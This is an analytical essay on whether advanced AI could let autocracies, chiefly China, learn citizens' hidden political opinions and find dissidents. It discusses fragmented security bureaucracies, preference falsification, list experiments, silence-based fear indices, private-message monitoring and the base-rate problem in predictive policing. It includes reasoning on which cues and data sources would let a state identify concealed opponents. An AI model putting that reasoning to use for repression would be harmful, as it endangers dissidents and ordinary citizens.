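Complaints are an unreliable measure of discontent, though, because people write them only if they think somebody might help. When people lose that hope, or see complainers punished, they can write fewer letters even as discontent rises, and an analyst who looked only at the total might mistake the drop for contentment. Letters also reveal little about plots at the top. Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, lost power in November 1989 when senior colleagues turned against him. Pei similarly told the China Leadership Monitor that only regime insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi today. Insiders are few and know how surveillance works,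 so reading more of the public's mail would do little to expose them.

### AI as a way round a divided bureaucracy

The most recent work on what Chinese security officials want from AI points to a fragmented bureaucracy as the problem, rather than a shortage of analysts or data. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines "intelligentization", the integration of AI into internal security work. Decades of economic and social change have made China's internal security harder to manage. Xi has centralised political authority over it, but he hasn't unified the bureaucracy that does the work. Rinaldi and Mei describe AI as "a workaround, not a restructuring", with platforms designed to give the centre a better view of what is happening at lower levels.

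Suppose a factory stops paying its workers. The labour bureau has their complaints, the police have a record of two fights at the gate, and a neighbourhood official has heard about a meeting. None of them knows enough to expect a protest. A restructuring might put all three under one boss, who would be held responsible for failing to foresee it. A shared AI platform could instead combine their records and warn officials in the provincial capital, while each office kept its own boss, budget and habits. That would be quicker than reorganising three bureaucracies, and nobody would lose their job.

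The workaround solves the problem of scattered records but does much less about officials' reasons for distorting them. If the head of the labour bureau is a friend of the factory owner, he can leave complaints out of the system, and the district will look quiet on the platform. Replacing him with an AI agent might help if the agent reported more honestly, but that would be a restructuring rather than a workaround.

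Earlier attempts to join up Chinese police data give reason for caution. In 2004 police chiefs produced a plan for an integrated intelligence system, and by 2017 Schwarck had concluded that it gave every department and jurisdiction access to the same information. Yet in 2017 there was also a major effort to consolidate the data of provincial police bureaus, which NetAskari calls notoriously fragmented, and it was still going on in 2025. Rinaldi and Mei still describe a fragmented bureaucracy in 2026. Schwarck relied heavily on Chinese police writing about how the system was supposed to work, which may explain why he was too optimistic.

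Pei is more impressed than Rinaldi and Mei by how well the party coordinates surveillance. Both views can be right, because party committees can mobilise thousands of people to watch dissidents during a sensitive week even if two provinces' databases are incompatible.

Rinaldi and Mei warn that the push for AI may create new vulnerabilities even as it is meant to eliminate old ones. One likely vulnerability is shared error. Separate offices make different mistakes, so one can sometimes catch another's. If they all rely on the same platform, a person wrongly labelled dangerous in one province is labelled dangerous everywhere, and no other office rechecks a district wrongly labelled calm. Officials may also learn which entries set off an alarm and avoid making them. Leaders could then become more confident because they have a live map of the whole country, even though much of it comes from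 the same officials' reports.

Sensors could make the centre less dependent on those reports. According to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026), the predictive policing systems that Chinese institutions have proposed would draw on satellites and noise sensors as well as cameras and official reports. A local official would find it harder to tone down a noise reading than a written report. But sensors need upkeep. Pei points out that facial-recognition cameras stop working if nobody cleans them, and that China is very dusty. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of China's domestic security costs, and many of them are short of money.

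### Following a person and judging a mood

Labour was the main limit on tracing a known person. To follow a dissident across East Germany, the Stasi needed officers or informants along the way. Pei told Cheung that if someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai today, the Shanghai police know where she is as soon as she turns on her phone. Phones and hotel registers create the data automatically, and no official's career depends on falsifying it. A traveller can avoid some of this tracking by leaving her phone at home or, as Pei suggests, wrapping it in foil, but few people can live that way for long.

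Much of that gain came from phones and databases, before AI could do an analyst's job. A human team can reconstruct a few suspects' movements, meetings and payments in detail, but AI analysts could do this for everyone on a watch list and update the results every hour. A finding that surveillance states struggle to keep track of their known opponents is therefore unlikely to carry over to transformative AI.

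It is harder to say what has limited the search for unknown opponents. Pei thinks the Chinese system's biggest limitation is that it monitors known threats but can't foresee unknown ones. This is partly due to a shortage of analysts, since police don't examine the records of a billion people who have never caused trouble. AI could examine them, and might find someone who had bought loudspeakers, joined three new chat groups and visited a known activist. But it would find nothing useful about someone who first decided to protest on the morning of the protest, after hearing that her neighbours had died in a locked building.

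Good data was scarcest when governments tried to judge how many people secretly opposed them. More analysts would not have solved this problem for the Stasi, because people were guarded in the letters and conversations it monitored. To do better, an AI would have to infer opinions from things people hadn't thought to disguise.

Enforcing a single policy can be limited by shortages of both analysts and data. Lopez and Ottinger argue that China's 2026 law on ethnic unity is so broad that only AI can realistically provide the labour to enforce it. Their argument is strong for online posts, but the law also forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity in their children. An AI would have no data on those conversations unless a device was listening at home or a child repeated them at school.

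### Warnings that nobody acts on

Good information doesn't help a ruler who fails to use it. If the former Stasi officer was right that his ministry had reported shortages for years, the government knew about at least some of its problems and didn't solve them. He had an obvious interest in blaming the party, but East Germany's leaders would almost certainly have known that the shops were short of goods without reports from the secret police. To fix the shortages, they would have had to change the economy.

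A government can also know what is happening but respond too slowly. Pei says the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns surprised Beijing, partly because they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Shanghai's officials had to wait for instructions, and the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, did not meet that day. He thinks copycat protests will follow unless the authorities crack down within 24 hours. AI might have warned officials on Friday night, but those in Shanghai would still have needed permission to act.

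Some officials may prefer not to know what their subordinates are hiding. In Pan and Chen's account, a superior who lacks the resources to monitor his subordinates may leave a weak reporting system alone, even though he suspects they are concealing something. If a scandal breaks, he can blame them for hiding it. Cheap AI monitoring would weaken that excuse, because he could no longer plead a lack of staff, and records might show that he had received a warning. He therefore has a reason to keep such a system out of his office.

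J Prefecture's leaders seem to have had little to fear from information that was already public. By December 2016, Xi's anti-corruption campaign had been running for four years and had reached none of the prefecture-level officials there, including those whom citizens had accused by name or office on public websites.

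## Could a more capable AI recover true opinions from people who hide them?

A ruler whose AI could tell what frightened people really think would escape the dictator's dilemma, since he could silence them and still learn their opinions. Interrogators and suspicious spouses see through some lies, and an AI with more patience and a better memory should see through more. But some lies look exactly like the truth, and even a perfect analyst couldn't detect those. Anyone who regards distorted data as a temporary weakness of today's software is assuming that better software would see through most lies.

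### Two cities with the same record

Suppose two cities each have 1,000 adults, all of whom have to state whether they support the ruler. In one city, 400 people oppose him and 90 per cent of them hide it, so 40 admit their opposition. In the other, 100 people oppose him and 60 per cent of them hide it, which also leaves 40. In both cities, 96 per cent of adults profess support. If people word false professions of support just like sincere ones, an AI that reads only the statements can't tell which city they came from.

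Collecting more statements wouldn't help. If a share *o* of the population opposes the ruler and a share *h* of the opponents hides it, the visible share of dissent is

*v* = *o*(1 − *h*).

However precisely the AI measures *v*, it has one equation and two unknowns, *o* and *h*. If *v* is 4 per cent, opposition could be anything from 4 per cent to nearly everyone. In statistical terms, *o* is not identified, because different values of *o* would produce the same data. To find *o*, the AI has to learn *h* from something other than the count of professed supporters.

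A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the point general. Let *X* be what the ruler wants to know, *Y* the data and *Z* the conclusion that an AI draws from the data alone. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, and it is zero when *Y* is no help at all. The theorem is

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

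In words, processing data can lose information about *X* but never add any. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two cities and gives the AI that city's statements. Both cities' statements look the same, so *I*(*X*; *Y*) is zero, and the AI will guess the city correctly half the time, as anyone would with no data.

This theorem limits what an AI can learn, but the limit may be high. Real records contain much more information than a yes or a no, and human analysts probably extract only a small part of it, so a better AI could learn much more. *Y* also has to include everything the AI can draw on, such as what it learned in training about how frightened people talk, or traces of behaviour like purchases and movements. Whether distorted data is a temporary problem therefore depends on whether people who hide their opinions leave traces of those opinions anywhere the AI can see.

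### What a hedging phrase gives away

Suppose fear grows until everyone in both cities professes support. Some people add the hedge "I'm sure the leadership has its reasons", which appears in 30 per cent of false statements and 10 per cent of sincere ones. In the city with 400 opponents, 120 of them use it, and so do 60 of the 600 supporters. Two-thirds of the 180 people who use it are opponents, so an AI that detects the hedge can raise its estimate that the speaker is an opponent from 40 to 67 per cent.

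The phrase is also more common in the city with more opposition. Where 40 per cent of people oppose the ruler, 18 per cent use it, compared with 12 per cent where 10 per cent oppose him. An AI that knew how often opponents and other people use the phrase could calculate the true level of opposition in each city from these figures, but it would still be wrong about many individuals.

The AI would first have to learn those rates from people whose real opinions are known. In a harsh autocracy such people are rare, since many of them are in prison or abroad. A small error in the rates can also greatly change the estimate. If sincere supporters use the phrase 16 per cent of the time, then overall usage of 18 per cent means that only about 14 per cent of the city is opposed. An AI that assumed the old rate of 10 per cent would report that 40 per cent is opposed. A more intelligent AI would still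 lack the honest examples it needs, just as greater intelligence didn't make up for the missing dissent in Yang's experiment on censorship.

A capable AI would use many cues rather than a single phrase, though. Suppose it tracks 50 cues, each as informative as that phrase and all independent of one another. If it counts anyone who shows at least ten as an opponent, it will find about 96 per cent of opponents and misclassify between 2 and 3 per cent of supporters. No human analyst could track 50 faint habits in a million people, so AI has a real advantage here.

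This assumes the cues are independent, which is the weak point. People who hedge in one way tend to hedge in others, so a loyal but nervous clerk may show 15 of the 50 cues. If all of them reflect caution, the AI will measure caution very accurately and mistake it for opposition.

Real answers seem to contain such cues. In 2006 a nationwide survey in China coincided with a major political purge in Shanghai. After the purge, people in Shanghai expressed more support for the government when interviewers asked about it directly, but their answers to less direct questions suggested it had fallen. But inconsistent answers aren't always lies, because someone can sincerely trust the government and also dislike much of what it does.

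Language models can also guess personal traits, such as age or education, from a person's ordinary writing. An AI could then estimate that person's opinions by starting from the average for similar people. In an autocracy, however, that average comes from surveys that people answered cautiously, and different groups are cautious in different ways. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compares four studies of who conceals political opinions in China. Educated and better-off people tended to answer sensitive questions falsely, while poorer and less educated people more often declined to answer. The studies' findings on age conflicted. An AI that adjusted its estimates for each group would need to know these patterns better than the specialists do.

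### Why people drop a cue

Now suppose the police begin visiting people who use the hedging phrase. Opponents have the strongest reason to stop using it, but supporters hear about the visits and become careful too. Once both groups use the phrase equally often, the chance that someone who uses it is an opponent returns to 40 per cent, the same as the AI would have guessed without reading anything.

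*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats this kind of adaptation as a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It concludes that surveillance models will always lag behind the behaviour they are meant to predict.

That conclusion seems too strong, because people can drop only the cues they know about. If an AI combined thousands of tiny habits, even its operators might not know which ones mattered. A woman who had posted dutiful praise for a year and then got a visit from the police wouldn't know which habits to change. She could still post less, copy her praise from the newspaper or have a chatbot write it. If enough people did the same, false and sincere praise would become almost identical, as in the two cities, and the AI would need other evidence.

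A ruler could keep his cues useful by measuring opinion and never punishing anyone based on the results, but he would then have to give up using the system to find opponents. That would take unusual restraint, because an AI that estimates opposition by scoring individuals also produces a list of probable opponents, which his security police would want. Even restraint might not be enough, because people adapt to what they think the state is doing, and a rumour of arrests could spoil a cue as thoroughly as real arrests.

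### Asking in a way that hides the answer

Pollsters can also give people less reason to lie. The most popular technique is the list experiment. For *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used it in Russia in January 2015. They randomly divided about 1,600 people into two groups. One group saw a list of three politicians and said how many they supported, but not which ones. The other group did the same with Vladimir Putin added to the list. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, and because the groups were random, the difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they did. The gap was within the margin of error, so Putin's support looked mostly real.

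When the team repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, the gaps were much larger. In March 2021, 63 per cent supported Putin when asked directly, but the estimate from one of the lists was 40 per cent. This looked like a sharp rise in fear, since Russia had become more repressive in the meantime and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had just gone to jail.

But the researchers had also run the experiment with Fidel Castro, assuming that Russians have no reason to lie to a pollster about a dead Cuban leader. In March 2021, 56 per cent expressed support for Castro when asked directly and 34 per cent when asked through the list, a gap almost as large as Putin's. A few months later, support for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was 22 points lower through the list than in direct answers. People apparently undercount when a list gets longer, whoever is on it. The gaps for both Putin and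 Castro were even bigger when the lists used everyday statements instead of politicians.

Frye and colleagues think Putin was most likely about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. Their results for Navalny complicate this a little. His support was just over 20 per cent in direct answers and about the same on most lists. If the lists also undercounted his supporters, some of them must have hidden their support when asked directly.

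The evidence from China is similarly hard to interpret. According to Truex's *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025), Carter, Carter and Schick found that about 95 per cent of respondents supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but only 65 to 70 per cent did in a list experiment. They regard the lower figures as an upper limit on his real support, because people answering online may still have worried about surveillance. But the list experiment may also have understated his support. If Chinese respondents undercount long lists as much as Russians did in the Castro experiment, the method could account for most of the gap. Other studies of China have found a smaller gap or none. Truex concludes that support for the party is broad but that surveys overstate it, and notes that most of this research uses online samples, which over-represent young, urban and educated people.

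Li and colleagues avoid the problem of online samples by using a large face-to-face survey from 2015. Respondents said how many of four groups (doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers) they trusted, and half of them were given a list that also included county or district officials. The result implies that 23.4 per cent trusted the officials. In a separate 2014 survey, 37.8 per cent rated their trust in such officials at six or more out of ten. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the 14-point gap is only a rough measure of concealment.

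The other finding should worry a ruler more. When asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension reported more trust in local officials than people without, but that relationship disappeared in the list data. A government that relied on direct answers might expand welfare to win loyalty it wasn't getting. It also couldn't correct its polls by subtracting 14 points from every group's result, because the size of the distortion varies with the things it wants to study.

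AI could make list experiments cheaper and larger. The Russian estimates, based on 1,600 people, had a margin of error of about ten points either way. An AI that interviewed a million people would shrink that to almost nothing, but it wouldn't stop people from undercounting.

A more capable AI might even ruin the method. A respondent is safe only if nobody knows which of the other politicians she supports. If an AI had worked out from her posts that she liked exactly one of the other three, an answer of "one" would reveal that she didn't support Putin. Once people realised this, they would go back to giving the safe answer. List experiments protect respondents in Russia and China partly because nobody can yet work this out about everyone.

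### What silence reveals about fear

Fear might also show in the questions people refuse to answer. The political scientists Xiaoxiao Shen and Rory Truex used this idea to build an index of self-censorship from the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries. They took the share of people who gave no answer or said "don't know" to three questions about the government, democracy and human rights. From this they subtracted the share who did so on three harmless questions, to allow for people who had no opinions.

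Scores differed widely between autocracies. China's was among the highest, and Truex estimates that roughly 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime in surveys. In most other autocracies, including Singapore and Zimbabwe, people were about as willing to answer as people in democracies. Shen and Truex took this as a reason to doubt that people in every autocracy are pretending to like their governments.

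Shamaileh (2024), in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, argues that silence is a poor guide because very frightened people don't stay silent. Refusing to say whether you trust the government already suggests that you don't. He models an answer on a scale from 1, the most critical, to 5, which the regime likes best, with a refusal to answer in the middle at 3. If *d* is the cost of disagreeing with the regime and *c* is the discomfort of lying, a person's answer will be close to

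(5*d* + *c* × true opinion) / (*d* + *c*).

Suppose a woman's true opinion is 1 and her discomfort *c* is 0.5. When *d* is 0.1, the formula gives 1.7, so she criticises the government mildly. When *d* rises to 0.5, it gives 3, and she declines to answer. When *d* reaches its maximum of 1, it gives 3.7, and she expresses mild support. As repression grows, refusals increase and then fall.

Shamaileh simulated 2,000 states that had the same mix of opinions and differed only in how much their citizens had to fear. Three of these states, one of them a democracy and another a harsh autocracy, had the same index score. About 42 per cent of people in each were critics, but in the harsh autocracy none of them said so.

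Survey data from real countries look similar. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3 per cent of respondents said they lacked confidence in the government, and fewer than 2 per cent refused to answer. In Pakistan in 2001, many people refused to answer, yet over half of the respondents openly criticised the government. The argument assumes that people expect to be punished for silence as well as for criticism. Shamaileh accepts that refusals could be a reasonable measure where the state punishes only open dissent.

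Better AI would not make the index reliable, because a free country and a terrified one can get the same score. Shamaileh suggests that restrictions on free speech are a better guide to how far people inflate their answers. A ruler already knows how much speech he restricts. He may therefore know not to trust his polls, but he can't learn from that how people would have answered without the restrictions.

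### AI interviewers and lie detectors

Many people find it easier to talk to a machine than to a human interviewer. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), which asked about subjects such as personal finances and crime, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites many years of research in which people were franker about sensitive topics in automated surveys. It also cites a finding that people disclosed more about themselves to chatbots with a more conversational manner, but gave them slightly more answers meant to make a good impression.

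AI interviewers also get people to say more. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or an AI. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and collected roughly 65 per cent more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but their sample was too small to rule out a sizeable one. Their model had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that AI interviews on the scale of an ordinary survey bring out considerations and arguments that a long standard questionnaire misses.

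These results are encouraging for pollsters, but they probably don't carry over to frightened people. The students were discussing how they ask for help with their studies. A student who would rather tell a machine than a person that she is struggling wants to avoid being judged. In an autocracy, the danger lies in how the answer is used afterwards, and an AI interviewer keeps a perfect record of it. People who believe the government is behind the survey may well be more guarded with a machine.

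Interviews can also change the opinions they are meant to measure. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed politics with chatbots. Participants gave more thoughtful answers than in a traditional survey, but explaining their reasons seemed to polarise their views slightly. A ruler who had an AI ask millions of citizens to explain their grievances might leave some of them angrier.

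Lie-detection software would be more useful to an autocrat, since it could work on what people have already said. The title of *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) suggests that progress has been disappointing. A lasting ceiling would be consistent with a limit on how much people's words reveal, but it wouldn't prove one.

Political lies should be among the hardest to detect. Someone giving a false alibi has to invent times and places, which an investigator can check. Someone who falsely claims to support the General Secretary only has to repeat a phrase that the state supplied, that he has practised since school, and that sincere supporters also use. Researchers can ask volunteers to lie about a holiday, but they can't easily collect thousands of professions of loyalty from an autocracy and find out which were false. Without such examples, they can't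 train a detector for this kind of lie or measure its error rate.

### Opinions people share in private

The best case for recovery is that an AI could read every private message a platform stores. It wouldn't need to detect lies, because people who lie to pollsters often tell their friends the truth. The messages would be new data, so the data-processing inequality wouldn't rule this out.

Conversations with chatbots could reveal even more. People might ask a chatbot how to move money abroad, whether a rumour about the leader's health is true, or how to word a complaint about a local official. They want an answer, so they have little reason to pretend. *Disclose with Care* (2026) is about privacy controls for chatbots that interview people, but a state that wanted to read the conversations would have little reason to offer such controls.

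Private conversations could also provide the honest examples that the AI lacked. If it compared what 100,000 people told their friends with what the same people posted in public, it could learn how often opponents and supporters use each hedging phrase. It could then estimate the opinions of people whose private messages it had never seen. Those estimates would be somewhat off, because people who speak freely on a monitored app are probably less afraid than others, or less careful. The estimates would still be much more accurate than a count of public praise.

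Citizens would adapt to this too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes people who move from public posts to private chats, use coded language or leave their phones at home. After the first well-publicised arrest over a question to a chatbot, millions of people would stop asking such questions.

But this kind of caution is tiring and inconvenient. A family that doesn't trust its phones has to wait until everyone is in the same room to talk, and someone who won't ask a chatbot about emigration has to find a person who knows. Most people will not stay this careful about small things like the price of pork or a rude official, and an AI could learn a good deal from such complaints. The people with the most to hide will make the greatest effort, so the AI would probably get a better picture of ordinary discontent than of committed opposition.

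A ruler with transformative AI and access to private messages would probably have a fair idea of how unpopular he was, and a better one than the Stasi could have given him. To that extent, the distortion of data is temporary. His estimates would be least accurate where repression was harshest, because people there would have learned to be guarded with everyone. The estimates would also become less accurate each time he used them to punish somebody.

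### Who moves first

Even a ruler who knew exactly how many people opposed him might not see a revolt coming. As Kuran argued, whether a revolt spreads depends on how many others each person would need to see revolting before joining in, and a count of opinions doesn't reveal that.

Two hypothetical towns each have ten people, eight of whom oppose the ruler. In the first town, one opponent is willing to protest alone, another will join once she sees one protester, a third once he sees two, and so on up to the eighth, who needs to see seven. All eight end up protesting. The second town is identical, except that the second opponent needs to see two protesters instead of one. The first opponent protests, nobody joins him, and he goes home. An AI that could read everyone's opinions would report 80 per cent opposition in both towns, despite the different outcomes.

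To predict the difference, an AI would have to know each person's tipping point almost exactly. Tipping points are harder to discover than opinions because people often don't know their own. A woman may often tell her sister that she hates the government without considering how many strangers she would need to see protesting in the street before she joined them. That number might also depend on whether the police looked hesitant that morning. Her messages and searches can't record a decision she hasn't made yet, so the AI would lack the information it needs.

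Opinions can also shift while a protest is growing. *Endogenous Popularity* reports experiments in four Russian surveys that changed what people believed about Putin's popularity. This changed how much they supported him, and list experiments indicated that the change was genuine. If a protest makes a ruler look unpopular, some of his sincere supporters may turn against him, and an estimate of his support from the week before will be out of date.

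Knowing the level of opposition would still be valuable. A ruler who learned that 40 per cent of a city opposed him, when he had assumed 10, could dismiss a hated governor or keep troops nearby, even if he couldn't predict whether or when a protest would start. In Gehlbach and his co-authors' game, the ruler most at risk is the one who gambles that public support is sincere, and he could use a private estimate of opposition to judge when to avoid that gamble.

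The estimate would help the ruler only while it stayed private. If an official leaked the 40 per cent figure, people who had thought they were almost alone would learn that many others shared their views, and fewer of them would wait for others to act first. The more accurate people believed the AI to be, the more dangerous the leak would be.

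## Would better AI end the false alarms?

A ruler may know that 40 per cent of a city opposes him without knowing which residents are about to organise a protest. To find them, his police need software that scores individuals, and some of the scores will be wrong. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that such errors will remain a problem for autocrats however good AI becomes. Part of their argument is strong, but the part that rests on arithmetic is weaker than it looks.

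### The calibration dilemma

Somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the risk score above which the police act. With a lower threshold, the police miss fewer real threats (false negatives) but bother more innocent people (false positives), and raising it does the reverse. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

They expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening control around sensitive dates and loosening it abruptly after a backlash. Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. On 7 December 2022, soon after the "white paper" protests, Beijing sharply eased its restrictions, while the authorities kept detaining or pressuring some of the protesters. The example is imperfect because the restrictions were meant to stop infections rather than dissent, and the economy was suffering too.

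Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why better AI won't remove the dilemma. Active dissidents are so rare that even an accurate system will flag far more innocent people than real threats. Citizens learn to avoid the signals police rely on. Officials also distort the data, suppressing alerts when their superiors demand stability and inflating them when their superiors demand vigilance.

Adaptation and distortion could continue under much better AI, because they come from what people do to the data. The effect of rarity depends on the system's error rate, which better AI might reduce.

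### Ten threats among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It would catch about ten threats and wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else, about 10,000 people. That is roughly 1,000 innocent people for every real threat. They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events".

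The arithmetic is easier to test as a formula. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of the population that poses a threat. Let *s* be the share of threats that the system catches and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

More processing power can't change the formula or the base rate. But it can reduce *f* if the data contain differences between threats and innocent people that today's software misses. If the system still catches 99 per cent of the threats, the results are:

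| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number per million | Real threats as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

At the lowest false-alarm rate, half the people on the list are real threats. London's face-matching cameras already have a lower rate, about one false alert per 300,000 faces, but recognising a face is much easier than predicting a protest.

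The police in the example could also shorten their list without better AI, by raising the threshold. Suppose the scores of innocent people and of threats follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for the system to be right 99 per cent of the time about both groups. If the police raised the threshold until only 100 innocent people were above it, they would still catch about eight of the ten threats. With only ten innocent people above it, they would catch six or seven. Real scores may not follow bell curves at the extremes, so the police could miss more threats than this.

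Better AI would move the curves further apart, so the police would miss fewer threats at any given number of false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that it can shift where the trade-off emerges. They are right that some trade-off would remain, but it wouldn't be much of a dilemma for a ruler whose police missed one threat in ten and bothered ten innocent people per million.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system scans people. If it scans everyone daily and makes fresh mistakes each time, a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent adds up to about 3,650 false alarms per million people a year. Fewer people would be affected if it kept wrongly flagging the same ones.

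The base rate also rises as a revolt grows. If 5 per cent of a city's million residents are ready to march, the original system flags 49,500 of them and 9,500 others, so 84 per cent of the people on its list are real threats. The main problem is then that the police can't arrest 49,500 people. Rarity is therefore a much bigger problem for a ruler looking for the first few organisers than for one facing a revolt already under way.

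### When more data makes false alarms worse

In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, the mathematician Pollanen (2025) gives a reason to doubt that more data will reduce error rates. He considers a system that checks each person for 1,000 warning signs, such as having visited a particular place, and flags anyone with at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing each sign, and so shows five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, the system flags about 226. The chance of an innocent person showing 15 signs chosen in advance is only about three in 10³⁵, but the system flags people for any combination of 15.

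Suppose the police then add another 1,000 signs of the same kind and keep the threshold at 15. An innocent person now shows ten signs on average, and the number of false alarms rises to about 83,000. If the police also double the threshold to 30, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.25. More data therefore increases false alarms when the police don't raise the threshold to match.

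Pollanen claims that beyond a certain scale neither a new threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure. By his strict standard, a system is unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person, but few autocrats would care about one. His model also covers only rules that count matches, and leaves out how many signs a real threat would show. A capable AI analyst would do more than count, and could work out, for example, that eight of a man's 15 signs came from his job as a delivery driver.

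### A second opinion from another AI

Police can check a flag before acting on it. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that having people check every alert creates a backlog, while leaving alerts unchecked lets small error rates do great damage. If a human analyst needs an hour for each file, checking 10,000 files would keep about six analysts busy for a year, and checking that many every week would take nearly 300. AI that matched human analysts would clear this backlog, so the shortage of checkers is a capability limit.

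The check removes more false alarms when the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose an AI analyst reads all 10,000 files and is also right 99 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent of the first system's, it wrongly confirms 100 innocent people and keeps nearly all ten threats. A third independent check would leave one innocent person.

Now suppose that the files of 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent people mislead every system that reads them. The second check leaves those 1,000 people plus 1 per cent of the other 9,000, or 1,090. A third check leaves about 1,000, and further checks would leave the same 1,000.

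Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

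Larger panels help less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

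The evidence closest to police work comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. None of these studies tested models on judging suspects, so we can't use them to estimate the share of files that would mislead every system. But they do give us good reason not to assume that different systems' errors would be independent.

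Some shared errors come from information missing from the file. Suppose a wedding singer buys two loudspeakers and messages 40 strangers about meeting in a square on Saturday. If his file doesn't mention his job, any sensible analyst might suspect a protest. Ten more analysts reading the same file may not clear him, but one who looks up his tax record will. An AI that could gather new evidence on all 10,000 people would therefore remove many more false alarms than one that only reread their files.

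### People with identical records

Even an AI that used every record perfectly would make some errors. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) divides prediction error into two parts. Learning error is like a capability limit in that better methods reduce it, but more training examples also reduce it. Irreducible error is an information limit. It exists because people with identical records do different things, and only changing the task, such as by collecting other data, can reduce it.

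Hundreds of researchers competed to predict how American children were doing at age 15. To predict school grades, they had 12,942 pieces of information collected between each child's birth and age nine. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where zero means guessing the average for everyone and one means perfect prediction. The competition covered five other outcomes. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best score was about 0.23 for material hardship and no more than 0.06 for the other four.

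Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. The best algorithm predicted that a boy they call Charles would have average grades of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No data from before he was ten could have revealed this. Police face the same difficulty in predicting that someone will join a protest because she happens to pass it on her way home.

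Police have advantages over these researchers, though. They can use yesterday's messages to predict tomorrow's behaviour, while the researchers were predicting six years ahead. The researchers also had only 2,121 children to learn from, so some of their error was probably learning error. Their low scores show that a mass of data doesn't guarantee good predictions, but they don't show how well an AI could predict protest.

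Suppose that four of the ten threats will decide to protest only on the day, and until then their records look like those of 20,000 other angry residents. Even a very capable AI would have no basis for ranking those four above the rest. The police could flag the whole group, flag some of it at random, or flag nobody and miss all four. A better AI could still find the other six with few false alarms if they had left traces of their plans. The calibration dilemma would then remain for people without plans, but largely disappear for organisers who had to communicate with others.

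### How well can anyone predict rare violence?

The most encouraging result for a security ministry comes from Chicago. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. In the version published in 2026, almost 17 per cent of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot, a rate 106 times the city's average.

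That is impressive, but 83 per cent of the 500 were false alarms. At that average rate, Chicago's population of about 2.7 million would have included over 4,000 victims, so the list contained only about 2 per cent of them. A longer list would have included more victims, but also a larger share of false alarms.

Results for suicide and self-harm are worse. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that the algorithms were no more accurate than traditional risk questionnaires. About one person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide each year. At that base rate, an algorithm with roughly the accuracy found in these studies would be correct for only 0.1 per cent of the people it flagged.

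Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* used the type of neural network behind today's language models. The 5 per cent of patients with the highest risk scores included between 34 and 45 per cent of those who later died by suicide. That is at least six times better than choosing patients at random, but fewer than 2 per cent of the patients in this high-risk group died by suicide.

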